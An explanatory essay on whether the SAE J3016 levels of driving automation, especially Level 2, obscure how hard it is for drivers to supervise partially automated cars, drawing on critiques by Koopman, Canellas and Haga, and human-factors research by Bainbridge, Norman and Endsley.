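# Do the SAE levels of driving automation hide how hard supervision is?

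## What the SAE levels ask of the driver

The SAE levels of driving automation classify, from 0 to 5, the features that take over some or all of the work of driving a car. SAE International, an association of engineers, defines the levels in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually known by its document number, J3016. Regulators, carmakers and journalists use the levels as shorthand for how much of the driving a car does and how much is left to the person in the driver's seat.

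Much of the argument about the levels concerns Level 2, where the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and corrects the car's mistakes. Safety engineers and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) object that the label implies that anyone can do this watching, and that it groups together cars that behave very differently. Whether they are right depends partly on how well people can watch a machine, which experiments can test, and partly on what J3016 specifies.

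### Where the levels came from

Before SAE's scheme existed, the German Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) had sorted driving automation into five degrees in a report by Tom Gasser and colleagues on the legal consequences of automation. In May 2013 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), issued its own five levels, which it replaced with SAE's in 2016. SAE's committee largely adopted the German scheme, according to SAE International, and added a sixth level for a car that can drive itself anywhere.

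The first edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), defined in detail only the three highest levels, in which the system does all of the driving. It listed Level 2, but the detailed definition came in the September 2016 revision, which covered all six levels (SAE International, 2016). Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, describe a similar development, in which the document began as common terminology and its recognition of human roles came later.

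SAE and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote the April 2021 edition together, and ISO published its counterpart that August. The changes SAE announced included a common name for Levels 1 and 2, "driver support". Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, told the editors of SAE's magazine that the aim was "a very bright line" between Levels 0 to 2, where a person is driving, and Levels 3 to 5, where the system is.

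The standards reseller Nimonik lists a revision of J3016 by SAE International (2026), dated September 20, 2026, with new one-line descriptions of the levels. Level 2 is now described as driver support for steering and speed "with continual driver supervision necessary". According to the accompanying notes, these short descriptions should not be taken for the definitions, and J3016 is not a safety standard. DIN, the German standards body, says work on a replacement for ISO's 2021 text began in August 2023, but ISO still listed that text as the published edition in July 2026. The arguments over Level 2 developed around the 2021 wording, and the clause numbers people cite come from that edition.

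### Who does which part of the driving

The *dynamic driving task* is the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, controlling speed, planning manoeuvres, signalling, and noticing and responding to what happens. It does not include choosing a destination or route. *Object and event detection and response* is the part of this task that involves noticing and reacting to things on the road, such as a cyclist, a red light or a mattress falling off a lorry. The *operational design domain* is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed a feature, such as motorways in fair weather.

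When the system breaks down or reaches the edge of its domain, someone or something has to carry on driving or bring the car to a safe stop. J3016 calls this *fallback*. SAE International sorts features into levels according to who does each of these jobs and whether the feature works everywhere or only within a limited domain.

| Level | Steering and speed | Noticing and responding | Fallback | Where it works |
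|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 2, partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited domain |
| 3, conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who takes over on request | Limited domain |
| 4, high driving automation | System | System | System | Limited domain |
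| 5, full driving automation | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

The main change between Levels 2 and 3 is in the column for noticing and responding. A person must keep watching the road at Level 2 but may stop at Level 3 if they can take over when the system alerts them.

### The driver's work at Level 2

A Level 2 feature does part of the detection itself, since it must detect lane lines to follow them and the car ahead to keep a distance. The definition therefore leaves the driver to *complete* the detection and response, because there are, as SAE International puts it, "some events that it is not capable of recognizing or responding to". J3016 doesn't specify how many events or which ones. The entries in its table are minimum capabilities, so a feature that fails to detect any red lights and one that misses one in ten thousand can both be Level 2.

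While a Level 2 feature is on, the driver must do whatever part of the driving the system does not, supervise the system and intervene where necessary, decide when it is appropriate to switch the feature on or off, and take over all of the driving immediately if the situation demands it. The driver has the same duties at Level 1, where the system handles either steering or speed but not both. The Level 2 system steers and controls speed, and it disengages immediately when the driver asks.

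A Level 3 system, by definition, detects when it has failed or is about to leave the conditions it was designed for, and prompts the person in good time to take over. A Level 2 feature does not have to do either. It also does not have to refuse to run on roads its maker did not design it for, so the driver must recognise those roads. Wendling said in the interview with SAE International that Super Cruise, General Motors' hands-free system, does not guarantee a warning every time something goes wrong, which is why a camera checks that the driver is paying attention.

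J3016 also uses "system failure" more narrowly than most people would. The term covers a camera fault that stops a feature from detecting lane markings, but not a temporary lapse that comes from the inherent limits of a Level 1 or Level 2 design. Suppose lane centring follows an old line of paint towards a barrier because its software cannot tell old paint from new. Under J3016, this is an event that the feature cannot handle rather than a system failure, and the driver is there to complete the task.

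SAE International defines "monitor" and "supervise" differently, though people often use the words interchangeably. Monitoring means taking in and processing, in real time, the information needed to operate a vehicle. Both people and machines can do it, and they may monitor the road, the vehicle, the automation or the person in the seat. Only the driver supervises, which involves monitoring how a Level 1 or Level 2 feature performs, responding when it does something inappropriate, and doing the rest of the driving. In SAE International's example, a driver notices that adaptive cruise control is not keeping its distance from the car ahead in a bend, and brakes.

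Supervising also differs from being *receptive*, the state J3016 expects of a person at Level 3. A receptive person can notice an alert without watching for it, as people do with a fire alarm. A supervising driver has to keep checking both the road and the feature rather than wait for an alert.

These definitions set no standard for supervising well. They don't specify a reaction time, the share of the system's errors that a driver ought to catch, or how long a person can be expected to keep supervising. SAE's texts even differ in tone on where the driver should look. In a one-page chart for the public, SAE International (2021) tells Level 2 drivers that they "must constantly supervise". But according to a note in J3016, monitoring the road does not require eyes on the road continuously, since drivers also glance away to tune a radio or read a sign and still drive competently.

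The drafters knew that drivers' attention can slacken. They describe checks on the driver as a remedy for misuse, "including over-reliance due to complacency", and think them useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3. But the definition of Level 2 does not require such checks. Wendling said in 2021 that every Level 2 system on the road had some form of driver monitoring, most commonly a sensor in the steering wheel. Wendling also said that drivers could defeat Tesla's version by hanging a weight on the wheel.

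### How a feature gets its level

Under clause 8.2 of J3016, the manufacturer assigns a feature's level according to its *design intent*, meaning what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and what it expects the person to do. J3016 states that no complete set of tests could conclusively verify the level of an automated driving system, its term for a system at Levels 3 to 5. A note to its decision chart, which covers every level, adds that one cannot answer the chart's questions by observation.

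It makes sense to assign levels by design intent, because performance alone does not reveal it. An engineer could follow a car for a month, see it make no mistakes, and still not know whether its maker relies on someone to supervise it. A feature designed for Level 5 also stays at Level 5 after it meets a road it cannot handle.

SAE International applies this rule to a test vehicle whose maker is developing a Level 4 feature. A test driver supervises and intervenes, but the feature is still Level 4 because that is what the maker intends to produce. The test driver's job may be hard to tell apart from a Level 2 driver's, even though the features have different levels because of what their makers intend.

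Under clause 8.3, the levels are *nominal*, meaning that the numbers serve as names and do not rank features by merit, technical sophistication or order of arrival on the market. If so, they cannot rank features by how easy they are to supervise either. The same clause rules out fractions such as 2.5. Wendling told SAE International's editors that "There is no such thing as Level 2-Plus", a label popular with suppliers. Wendling reasoned that the person in the driver's seat either has to keep paying attention or does not, and that a car that does all the driving except when "it screws up" still needs a driver.

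That position is coherent, but the drafters did not hold to it consistently. When they explain how they adapted the German scheme, they mention distinctions that allow "a step-wise progression through the levels". Six consecutive numbers look like a ladder, and a clause on page 36 of a technical document does little to stop people from reading them as one.

The jobs in the table are *roles*. A role is what a person is expected to do, given the system's design, whatever they actually do. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on but "still has the role of driver". Similarly, someone who falls asleep at Level 3 still has the role of being ready to take over. The 2026 edition listed by Nimonik keeps the passage on roles almost word for word.

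The definition works for dividing functions between a person and a machine, because who should do a job is a separate question from who did it. But under this definition, no evidence about how drivers behave could show that a feature's Level 2 label is wrong, and critics of the levels have emphasized this. The drafters would reply that they never meant the label as a judgment about safety. Clause 8.1 describes J3016 as a convention that imposes no requirements, and warns against concluding from a feature's level that it is unsafe. Requirements for Level 2 features come chiefly from regulators and safety-rating bodies.

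### Two features with one label

To count as Level 2 on the road, a car must at least combine lane centring with adaptive cruise control. Lane centring steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Adaptive cruise control holds a chosen speed and slows for the vehicle ahead. SAE International's public chart lists the two working at the same time as its example of Level 2, and either one alone as Level 1.

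Lane keeping assistance, which nudges the car back when it drifts towards a line, and automatic emergency braking are outside Levels 1 to 5 because they act only for a moment and leave the driver's role unchanged. Conventional cruise control is also outside these levels because, although it holds a speed for as long as the driver likes, it does not respond to anything on the road.

A *basic Level 2 feature* combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control to follow one road. The driver still makes every turn, stops at every red light and decides when to give way. Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise were both Level 2 when Wendling discussed them in 2021, and both mainly followed a lane.

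A *door-to-door Level 2 feature* also handles turns, junctions and traffic lights. The driver enters a destination and may reach it without touching the pedals, yet remains responsible throughout. The best-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which the company renamed "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" in 2024. J3016 gives the driver the same four duties with a door-to-door feature as with a basic one, but the duties involve different work. On a left turn across traffic in an American city, a driver with a basic feature picks a gap and steers through it, while a driver with a door-to-door feature has to work out which gap the car has picked, judge whether it is wide enough, and brake in time if it is not.

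The document has no obvious place for a supervised feature that drives door to door. SAE International distinguishes features by how much of a trip they cover. Some perform a single manoeuvre, such as parking. A "sub-trip" feature leaves a person to do all of the driving for at least part of every trip, and a "full-trip" feature drives the whole way. The document defines full-trip features as automated driving systems, which means Level 3 or above. A feature that can drive from the driveway to the office car park under supervision covers too much of the trip to be a sub-trip feature, but it doesn't count as a full-trip feature because its maker intends it to be supervised.

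The drafters acknowledge in section 6 that a wide range of features may share a level. They also acknowledge that who does the driving and where the feature works are independent matters, which they combined into a single scale "for simplicity". They add that an accurate description of a feature must give both its level and its operational design domain. The two examples would then be labelled differently, one as "Level 2, on motorways" and the other as "Level 2, on motorways and city streets". A buyer would know where each feature works, but not how often it errs there or how many seconds the driver has to correct the error.

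## The case that the levels hide the work of supervision

Critics of the levels argue that the Level 2 label leaves out whether a person can supervise the car, and that this omission suits companies that would rather not be held responsible for crashes. Most of their arguments rest on particular passages of J3016, so readers can check them against the text.

### Supervision as leftover work

Canellas and Haga, who study how people work with automation in aviation and military operations, criticize the Level 2 definition in *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020). They call the driver's duties *leftover allocation*, meaning that engineers automate every task the technology permits and assume the human will do the rest. In J3016, the first duty of a Level 2 driver is to perform "the remainder" of the driving task.

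Canellas and Haga compare supervising driving automation to working on an assignment in a team of two. Only one member has the instructions. The other knows that their teammate may become unable to continue, and that they must then finish the assignment immediately and without warning. If the team fails, the member without instructions takes all the blame. Canellas and Haga ask whether that person would feel they had to watch their teammate the whole time, and at what point it would be easier to do the work alone.

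The comparison is unfair in one respect, because drivers do know how to drive. They usually lack knowledge of the automation, such as which junctions it handles badly or whether its camera has detected the lorry parked ahead. J3016 does little to fill this gap. In clause 8.2, SAE International expects manufacturers to explain a feature's capabilities and limitations, for instance in the owner's manual, but only for automated driving systems, which are Level 3 and above.

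Citing research from 1951 onwards, Canellas and Haga argue that people cannot keep up monitoring for long. They also doubt that the tasks left to the driver add up to a job anyone could do, because the driver has to judge when to switch the system off, although much of what that decision depends on is hidden, and then take over everything at once with no particular help from the car. Experiments have to show whether drivers do as badly as the research predicts. The second objection is to how the driver's job is defined, and the text of J3016 gives it some support.

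The four duties of the Level 2 driver are almost word for word those of the Level 1 driver. Even the short descriptions that SAE International introduced in September 2026 distinguish the two levels only by whether the system supports steering or speed (Level 1) or both (Level 2). Yet a driver with only adaptive cruise control still has to steer, and so has to look at the road. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman (2024) writes that once the car takes over the steering, the driver "will drop out".

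J3016 also says that driver monitoring is less necessary at Level 1 than at Level 2, because evidence from the field has not shown significant misuse of Level 1 features. Drivers at the two levels evidently behave differently, even though J3016 lists the same duties for both.

Automation also gives the driver the new task of watching for the system's errors. SAE International counts "undiagnosed driving automation system errors" among the events that someone has to detect. In an example Koopman gave in 2022, a fire engine has stopped on the motorway ahead. An ordinary driver who sees it brakes, but a supervising driver must also guess whether the car has detected it and decide how long to wait before stepping in. Koopman called it "a bit of a leap of faith" to assume that a competent driver is also a competent monitor.

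Defenders of J3016 can reply that any feature short of full automation leaves some of the driving to people, and that listing this work does not amount to recommending it. This answers part of the charge, since carmakers choose what to automate and their customers would face the same problem without the levels. But J3016 describes the remaining work as if it were ordinary driving with two parts removed. In the 2018 edition, which Canellas and Haga quote, the driver intervenes "as necessary to maintain safe operation of the vehicle". The 2021 edition omits "safe", which fits a document that disclaims judgments about safety, though it leaves out the reason for having a supervisor.

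### What one label can cover

A car could cross the United States without its driver touching a control and still be Level 2, if the manufacturer intended a person to supervise it. Koopman (2026) makes this point in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* to show how little the level indicates about performance. In practice, an advanced Level 2 car might be indistinguishable from a robotaxi.

Two cars with the same SAE level can differ in reliability, and this changes the driver's job. If a car stops at only half of all stop signs, its driver will not trust it and will be ready to brake at every one. If a car has stopped at 999 signs in a row, Koopman finds it hard to believe that anyone would still be ready to brake when it unexpectedly drives through the thousandth. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described such effects in 1983 as "ironies of automation".

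Some errors are also easier to anticipate than others. If a car never responds to traffic lights, its driver can learn this on the first day and handle every light. Koopman argues that a car that stops at most lights may be more dangerous, because the driver cannot tell which one it will miss. He imagines a feature that handles vertical traffic lights but not horizontal ones. A warning in the manual that the car "might not detect all traffic lights" would give its driver nothing specific to look for. J3016 does not separate errors that are easy to anticipate from those that are not.

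The range of cars under the label is also widening. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News* that Mercedes-Benz planned to start offering its point-to-point driver assistance, MB.Drive Assist Pro, to early users in selected California cities in December 2026. Huang (2026) reports in *AI pushes autonomous driving toward a more pragmatic commercial model* that carmakers more generally are turning to "Level 2+" systems that mimic Level 3 performance. As supervised cars approach that performance, their drivers have reason to intervene less often.

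SAE's best reply is that the label specifies only who has to watch the road, which should be the same for every Level 2 car. SAE rejects fractional levels because they would blur the division of roles. A driver who heard that a car was Level 2.9 might well conclude that an occasional glance at the road was enough. This justifies keeping the driver's role the same across Level 2, but not withholding other information about the car. Koopman knows that J3016 forbids "Level 2+" but wants regulators to define it anyway, so that cars that turn at junctions come under stricter rules.

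### Safeguards that J3016 leaves optional

J3016 does not require a Level 2 system to check that the driver is watching or to prevent its use on roads it was not built for, though both can make supervision easier.

Koopman wants driver monitoring to become attention management, in which the car helps the driver stay attentive and withdraws the automation if the driver does not. After any crash that investigators attribute to inattention, Koopman would ask whether the monitoring system detected the inattention and whether the car then acted to reduce the risk. J3016 mentions Level 2 vehicles that brake to a stop when the driver gives no sign of supervising, but only to explain that this is not a "failure mitigation strategy", a term it reserves for features that need no supervision.

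SAE International also expects features to enforce their operating limits only from Level 3, so a Level 2 driver has to judge the conditions. The driver must decide, for example, how worn a lane marking can be before the camera loses it, or when haze on a mountain pass becomes fog. Koopman doubts that drivers can make such judgments, and suspects that those who have used a feature outside its limits without trouble come to see the limits as overcautious. Koopman says numerous severe crashes have followed when drivers left a Level 2 feature on outside its limits.

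Level 2 drivers, who have to catch errors unaided, may therefore get less warning than Level 3 drivers, who may look away from the road. This is partly because a system that perceives only part of the scene cannot reliably detect when it is beyond its limits. But the car can check some limits against a map. If a maker designs a feature for divided highways without cross-streets, the car can check the type of road before it lets the driver switch the feature on. Some companies restricted their features to particular roads, as Koopman noted in 2022, and others did not.

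J3016's drafters can answer that safeguards belong in other documents. ISO published one such document in 2025, eleven years after the first edition of J3016. *Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* includes a part on Level 2 and refers to J3016's international counterpart.

The American car industry's own trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, proposes in *Driver assist features not a license to snooze behind the wheel* that cars give inattentive drivers escalating warnings and then take corrective action. It also asks designers to consider misuse in advance and to treat cameras as part of the monitoring system, particularly for hands-off driving. These principles come close to what Koopman asks for, but they are recommendations, and a car that follows none of them is still Level 2. One of the corrective actions listed, switching the feature off,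 could even make matters worse, because it would give all of the driving to someone the car has just flagged as inattentive.

### Who takes the blame

After Walter Huang died in a Tesla that hit a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, in March 2018, Tesla said the crash could only have happened if he was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga describe this as Tesla and Uber's standard response to fatal crashes: the system was imperfect, the driver knew it, and an attentive driver would have prevented the accident. In their view, carmakers sell people the idea that they can sometimes just ride along, but after a crash treat them as if "they never stopped being the fully liable driver".

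The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human can absorb the blame, protecting the technology and its makers, even if that person had little control over what happened. Koopman applies the idea to supervised cars that drive almost the whole trip, because a supervising driver gives designers someone who may prevent a crash and someone to blame if one happens.

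Advertising can make the problem worse. In 2022 Koopman imagined a company whose commercials show drivers singing and clapping while the car steers. Koopman argued that such a company should have data showing that a driver could still recover from the system's worst error while clapping, and that it should not be able to blame a customer for clapping. Blame would not prevent the next crash either, because the threat of punishment does not make anyone react faster.

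Under J3016's definitions, a driver who neglects the role of driver still holds it, which makes it easy to treat the driver as the party at fault. SAE International warns against this inference, describing the levels as "technical rather than legal" and noting that "driver" may mean something else in law. But J3016's stated purposes include helping to settle the scope of laws and regulations, and it is meant to be useful in law, the media and public debate. It is unrealistic to expect lawyers and journalists to adopt the vocabulary without its ordinary meanings.

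A Level 2 label need not settle who is liable for a crash. Canellas and Haga write that an American court may hold a designer liable if scientists already knew of a systematic relationship between the type of accident and a precaution the designer did not take. They believe nearly 70 years of research on automation establishes such a relationship. If they are right, the label protects carmakers less than critics fear, because inattention can be foreseeable whoever has the role of driver. A court would still need to know which precaution was missing. Evidence that a gaze-tracking camera would have caught the lapse might show this, but a general finding that people monitor automation badly would not.

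The Alliance for Automotive Innovation defends the driver's responsibility by pointing to videos of people asleep at the wheel of moving cars. It calls this misuse because the systems require an attentive human driver, and few critics would disagree. Blame is harder to justify when a driver's attention drifts after an uneventful hour, since that driver may be trying to use the car as instructed. Koopman thinks it is wrong to blame this driver.

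### The Level 2 loophole

Many American state laws on autonomous vehicles apply only to features at Levels 3, 4 and 5, so a company can avoid them by declaring its feature Level 2. Koopman calls this the *Level 2 loophole*. A company could develop robotaxi technology, put a person in the driver's seat, and argue that the person is supervising it. It might even tell the public that the person is there only for legal reasons. Koopman also imagines a remote version, in which one person watches ten cars at once and the company calls them all Level 2.

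J3016 gives such a company little support. If the company intends to produce a driverless taxi, its feature is Level 4 throughout testing, even with a test driver who has to intervene. Remote supervision of ten cars by one person is also hard to fit into Level 2. SAE International defines a driver as someone who performs all or part of the driving in real time "for a particular vehicle", and a Level 2 driver has to be able to take over all of it immediately. One person could not do that for two cars that needed help at the same moment.

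It is hard to prove that a company has chosen the wrong level, because a regulator would have to establish the company's design intent from contracts, internal plans or what it tells investors. Legislators created the loophole by making their laws depend on a level that the regulated company chooses for itself. J3016 made this mistake easy because it is meant to help with drafting laws, yet outsiders cannot verify the levels it defines.

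In 2022 Koopman argued that no government should write the SAE levels into safety regulations. UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its lane and let the driver look away in slow traffic, already leaves them out.

### Numbers and teamwork

The level names in the 2021 edition run from "no driving automation" to "full driving automation", and every name in between describes how much the machine does. Canellas and Haga consider this the scheme's central flaw. They argue that driving with automation is teamwork, and that rating one member's abilities cannot describe a team. They cite the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who originated the idea of levels of automation in 1978 and later said that it was never meant as "a prescription for designing automation".

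The level numbers can also be misread. In 2022 Koopman expected carmakers to present their plans as a climb from Level 2 to 3 to 4, and called this a common mistake. As a counterexample, J3016 cites airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, which have worked at Level 4 for decades, whereas SAE International considers a Level 3 feature for open roads and bad weather much harder to build. A higher number doesn't mean more work for the human either, since a shuttle passenger has nothing to do while a Level 2 driver has to watch the road and the machine at the same time. Someone who reads the levels as successive stages may assume that Level 2 is undemanding because it comes early.

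The complaint about teamwork applies to the content of J3016 as well as the names. The standard allows a driver and a system to share the driving task and specifies which of them does what, but it does not cover how they keep each other informed. Of two Level 2 cars, one might show on its display that it has detected the fire engine ahead, while the other might show nothing until it brakes or fails to brake. The first would be much easier to supervise.

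Airlines had a similar problem with automation. In 1989, after a series of fatal accidents, an industry task force concluded that automating as much as possible had brought many of the expected benefits, but that designers did not yet know how to make automated systems fully compatible with the people using them. Canellas and Haga want NHTSA to learn from this before more drivers die. The problem may be even worse in cars, since airlines train their pilots and a car buyer may never read the manual.

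J3016 has changed in response to experience, as Eley and colleagues emphasize when they describe it as a "learning device". The old name for Level 2, "partial driving automation", did not mention the driver. The 2026 description does, which partly addresses the objection to the names, though the standard keeps the six numbers.

### When nobody responds at Level 3

Level 3 does not require continuous supervision, but the system still depends on a person to take over when it issues a *request to intervene*, and that person might not do so.

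J3016 sets no firm rule for what happens when a person doesn't respond to a Level 3 system's request to take over. After making the request, the system can continue driving for "at least several seconds", and it disengages after "an appropriate time". If the person still hasn't responded, the car "may" have a strategy for stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on. J3016 treats this strategy as a function of the vehicle rather than of the automated driving system, so a feature can qualify as Level 3 without it.

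J3016 also defines the person inconsistently. It calls someone in this position a *fallback-ready user*, which it defines as a user who is able to operate the vehicle and is receptive to requests. Yet under clause 8.2, a user who has fallen asleep, and so is no longer receptive, is still the fallback-ready user. The term is apparently meant to name both the person's condition and a role they keep even when that condition changes.

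The standard could be repaired in two fairly obvious ways. The first is to make the controlled stop compulsory, so that no Level 3 car carries on without a driver when its user fails to respond. This would be a modest change to the text, but a car stopped in a motorway lane is also a hazard. The second is to require the system to reach a safe condition by itself in every case, for example by pulling onto the hard shoulder. This would abolish Level 3, because a system that can always do this is Level 4 by definition.

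Koopman's view is close to the second repair. In that view, a Level 3 system has to keep the car reasonably safe until the driver has had time to respond, however long that takes, which in practice arguably makes it "a very low-end Level 4 system". J3016 rules out this description because it places any feature that sometimes relies on its user at Level 3. According to SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the main aim of that year's revision was to clarify the distinction between Levels 3 and 4. The revision clarified who is expected to act, but left the manufacturer to decide what happens after a failure to act.

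### What J3016 can answer for

SAE's general defence is that J3016 is only a classification and its use is voluntary. Its drafters set out to describe current industry practice, so the definition of Level 2 was unlikely to require a safeguard that some carmakers had not adopted. SAE adds in the 2026 edition that the document is not meant as guidance on how a system should operate safely.

The defence of the levels is strong on marketing, because a company that misleads its customers about who is driving cannot blame the definition. The drafters advise against calling any of these features "self-driving", and complain that people frequently misuse such terms for Levels 1 and 2. Tesla still uses the term in the name of a Level 2 feature. In its public chart, SAE International tells people that they are driving whenever a Level 2 feature is on, even with their feet off the pedals and their hands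 off the wheel.

Regulators are also responsible for how they use the levels. NHTSA adopted a classification that had never been presented as showing whether a car was safe to supervise. In 2018 the agency published design guidance that recommended systems consistent with drivers' limitations. Canellas and Haga accept that this addressed part of the problem, but object that NHTSA kept the underlying scheme and allowed companies to build cars around it.

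The defence is weaker where the text obscures the driver's work. SAE and ISO chose to give drivers identical duties at Levels 1 and 2, and to mention complacency in a note on monitoring rather than in the definition of Level 2. They could have stated in that definition that supervising a machine differs from driving, and that the difficulty depends on how the machine behaves. This would have described the role more fully without adding a requirement.

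Such omissions matter more because the levels are now widely used outside engineering. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) studied how drivers, carmakers and policymakers use them. Drivers see the levels in the media and consider them when buying a car, while carmakers and policymakers use them to communicate internally and with the public. The study found a mismatch between the topics J3016 covers and what these groups need from it, but concluded that proposing a clearly better taxonomy is "far from straightforward". Showing drivers how hard a car is to supervise would require some way of measuring that difficulty, which depends on the person as well as the car.

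## Why better automation can be harder to supervise

As a car makes fewer mistakes, its driver has less to correct, but also less reason to watch and less practice at stepping in. Psychologists who studied factories and aircraft described this problem decades before carmakers sold cars that steer themselves. Their work suggests why drivers might catch a smaller share of a car's errors as the car improves. The improved car may still crash no more often, because it also makes fewer errors. A simple calculation shows when one effect outweighs the other.

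### The ironies of automation

The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about industrial plants where a control system runs the process and an operator takes over in abnormal conditions. Bainbridge argues from earlier studies of plant operators and pilots and reports no new experiment.

Bainbridge argues that designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to eliminate the operator's job. They can automate only the tasks they know how to automate, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of the rest. Canellas and Haga made the same complaint about Level 2 in 2020. Bainbridge adds that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems, so the operator may have to catch those errors too.

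One of the leftover tasks is to watch the system. Citing experiments from 1950, Bainbridge writes that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour a display on which very little happens. An alarm has to monitor the system instead, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators write readings in a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. Similarly, steering-wheel sensors in cars can confirm that a hand is on the wheel, but not that the driver has noticed a cyclist.

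The other task is to take over, which requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few well-timed adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. After watching for a long time, the experienced operator may perform like the novice and be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the process or from a clumsy correction. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The same may be true of automated cars, since most people who supervise one today learned to drive without automation.

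An operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. In manually controlled plants, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once has no time for this and must decide with very little information. If an operator has to step in to help the automation, something has probably gone wrong, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

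The most successful automated systems may require the greatest investment in training, because they so rarely need help that their supervisors get almost no practice on the job. *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (Casner and Hutchins, 2019) works towards minimum training standards for people who drive partially automated cars.

Bainbridge rejects the idea of making a system fail more often to keep people alert, because operators would stop trusting it. In one study the paper cites, a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. A driver who hovers over the brake at every junction because the car is unreliable may be in a similar position.

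Not all of the argument applies to cars. Bainbridge calls monitoring an "impossible task" when engineers have installed a computer because human judgement is not good enough, since the operator then has no standard for checking the computer's decisions. Drivers usually have one. Anyone with a licence can tell that a car should not run a red light, without knowing what its software did. The loss of skill also depends on the feature. A driver with a basic Level 2 feature still practises making turns, while someone who uses a door-to-door feature every day may practise very little.

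Drivers often have less time to respond to a failure than operators of most industrial plants. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop within seconds required a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. A car that veers towards a barrier at motorway speed can hit it within seconds, and Level 2 relies on the driver to respond.

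### Norman's rival diagnosis

The cognitive scientist Donald Norman accepted that most of these problems occur, but in *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989) he blamed them on poor feedback rather than too much automation.

In two of its cases, the autopilot hid a growing problem. In 1985 the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the pull to the right until it could do no more, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before they recovered it. In the second case, a fuel leak unbalanced an airliner while the autopilot turned the control wheel to keep the plane level. The pilots noticed the wheel's position only after the second officer remarked on a puzzling fuel reading.

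Norman asks what would have happened if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have mentioned that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the crew would have started looking for the reason. Lane centring could hide a fault much as the autopilots did. If a tyre slowly lost pressure and the car began to pull to the right, the system would steer slightly to the left, and a driver with no hands on the wheel might not notice.

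According to Norman, such automation has an intermediate level of intelligence. It can take over work that people used to do, but it cannot handle every abnormality or keep people informed as a colleague would. Norman therefore recommends making it either less intelligent or more intelligent. Designers understandably neglect feedback, because the automation works without it.

The third case involves no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated during the approach, possibly because of a heart attack. The first officer made nearly all the required callouts and got no reply, but the captain rarely replied to anyone. Norman takes the crash as evidence that the problem is a lack of feedback, whether or not a machine is involved. It also shows that human partners can be poor at giving feedback. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle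 incapacitation in a simulator, a quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognize and correct the problem.

Norman and Bainbridge agree on more than Norman's title implies. Bainbridge had already warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure, and wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. They differ mainly over how much a better display can achieve, since Bainbridge expected operators to ignore a display if the system almost never failed. Norman's own experience partly supports Bainbridge's view. In an informal replay of the fuel leak in a 727 simulator, the second officer again missed the turned wheel, despite having read the accident report. Norman could reply that a turned wheel is much easier to miss than a spoken remark. But Norman conceded that nobody in 1989 knew how to build automation that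 made such remarks without becoming a nagging "back-seat driver".

Feedback in cars has another limit. A car can warn its driver that the lane markings are fading or that it is steering harder than usual, but it cannot warn about a pedestrian it has not detected. If a screen shows everything the car has detected, an attentive driver could notice that the pedestrian is missing, but only by repeatedly comparing the screen with the road, which is more work than watching the road alone.

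### From cockpits to cars

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), the human factors researcher Mica Endsley described an *automation conundrum*. As a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its operators have less *situation awareness*, which means knowing what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what will happen next. They also become less likely to be able to take over when needed.

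The conundrum combines two changes that can happen separately. A carmaker can automate more of the driving, for instance by enabling a basic Level 2 feature to handle turns and traffic lights, or it can reduce the errors in what the car already does. A new ability may well be unreliable at first, which would keep the driver alert.

Koopman's example of a car that stops at 999 stop signs and runs the thousandth illustrates the effect of reliability. After 999 correct stops, the driver can reasonably expect another, and would be right nearly every time. But someone who passed ten stop signs a day in a car with that error rate would run one about every 100 days.

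Koopman expects drivers to learn to trust a car one ability at a time. If a car has handled the first 20, 50 or 100 red lights, its driver will relax about red lights. If its lane keeping struggles where exit ramps split off, the same driver will stay alert there. Koopman doubts that a bold-face warning in the manual would undo what the driver has learned from the car. The same driver can therefore supervise one ability well and another poorly.

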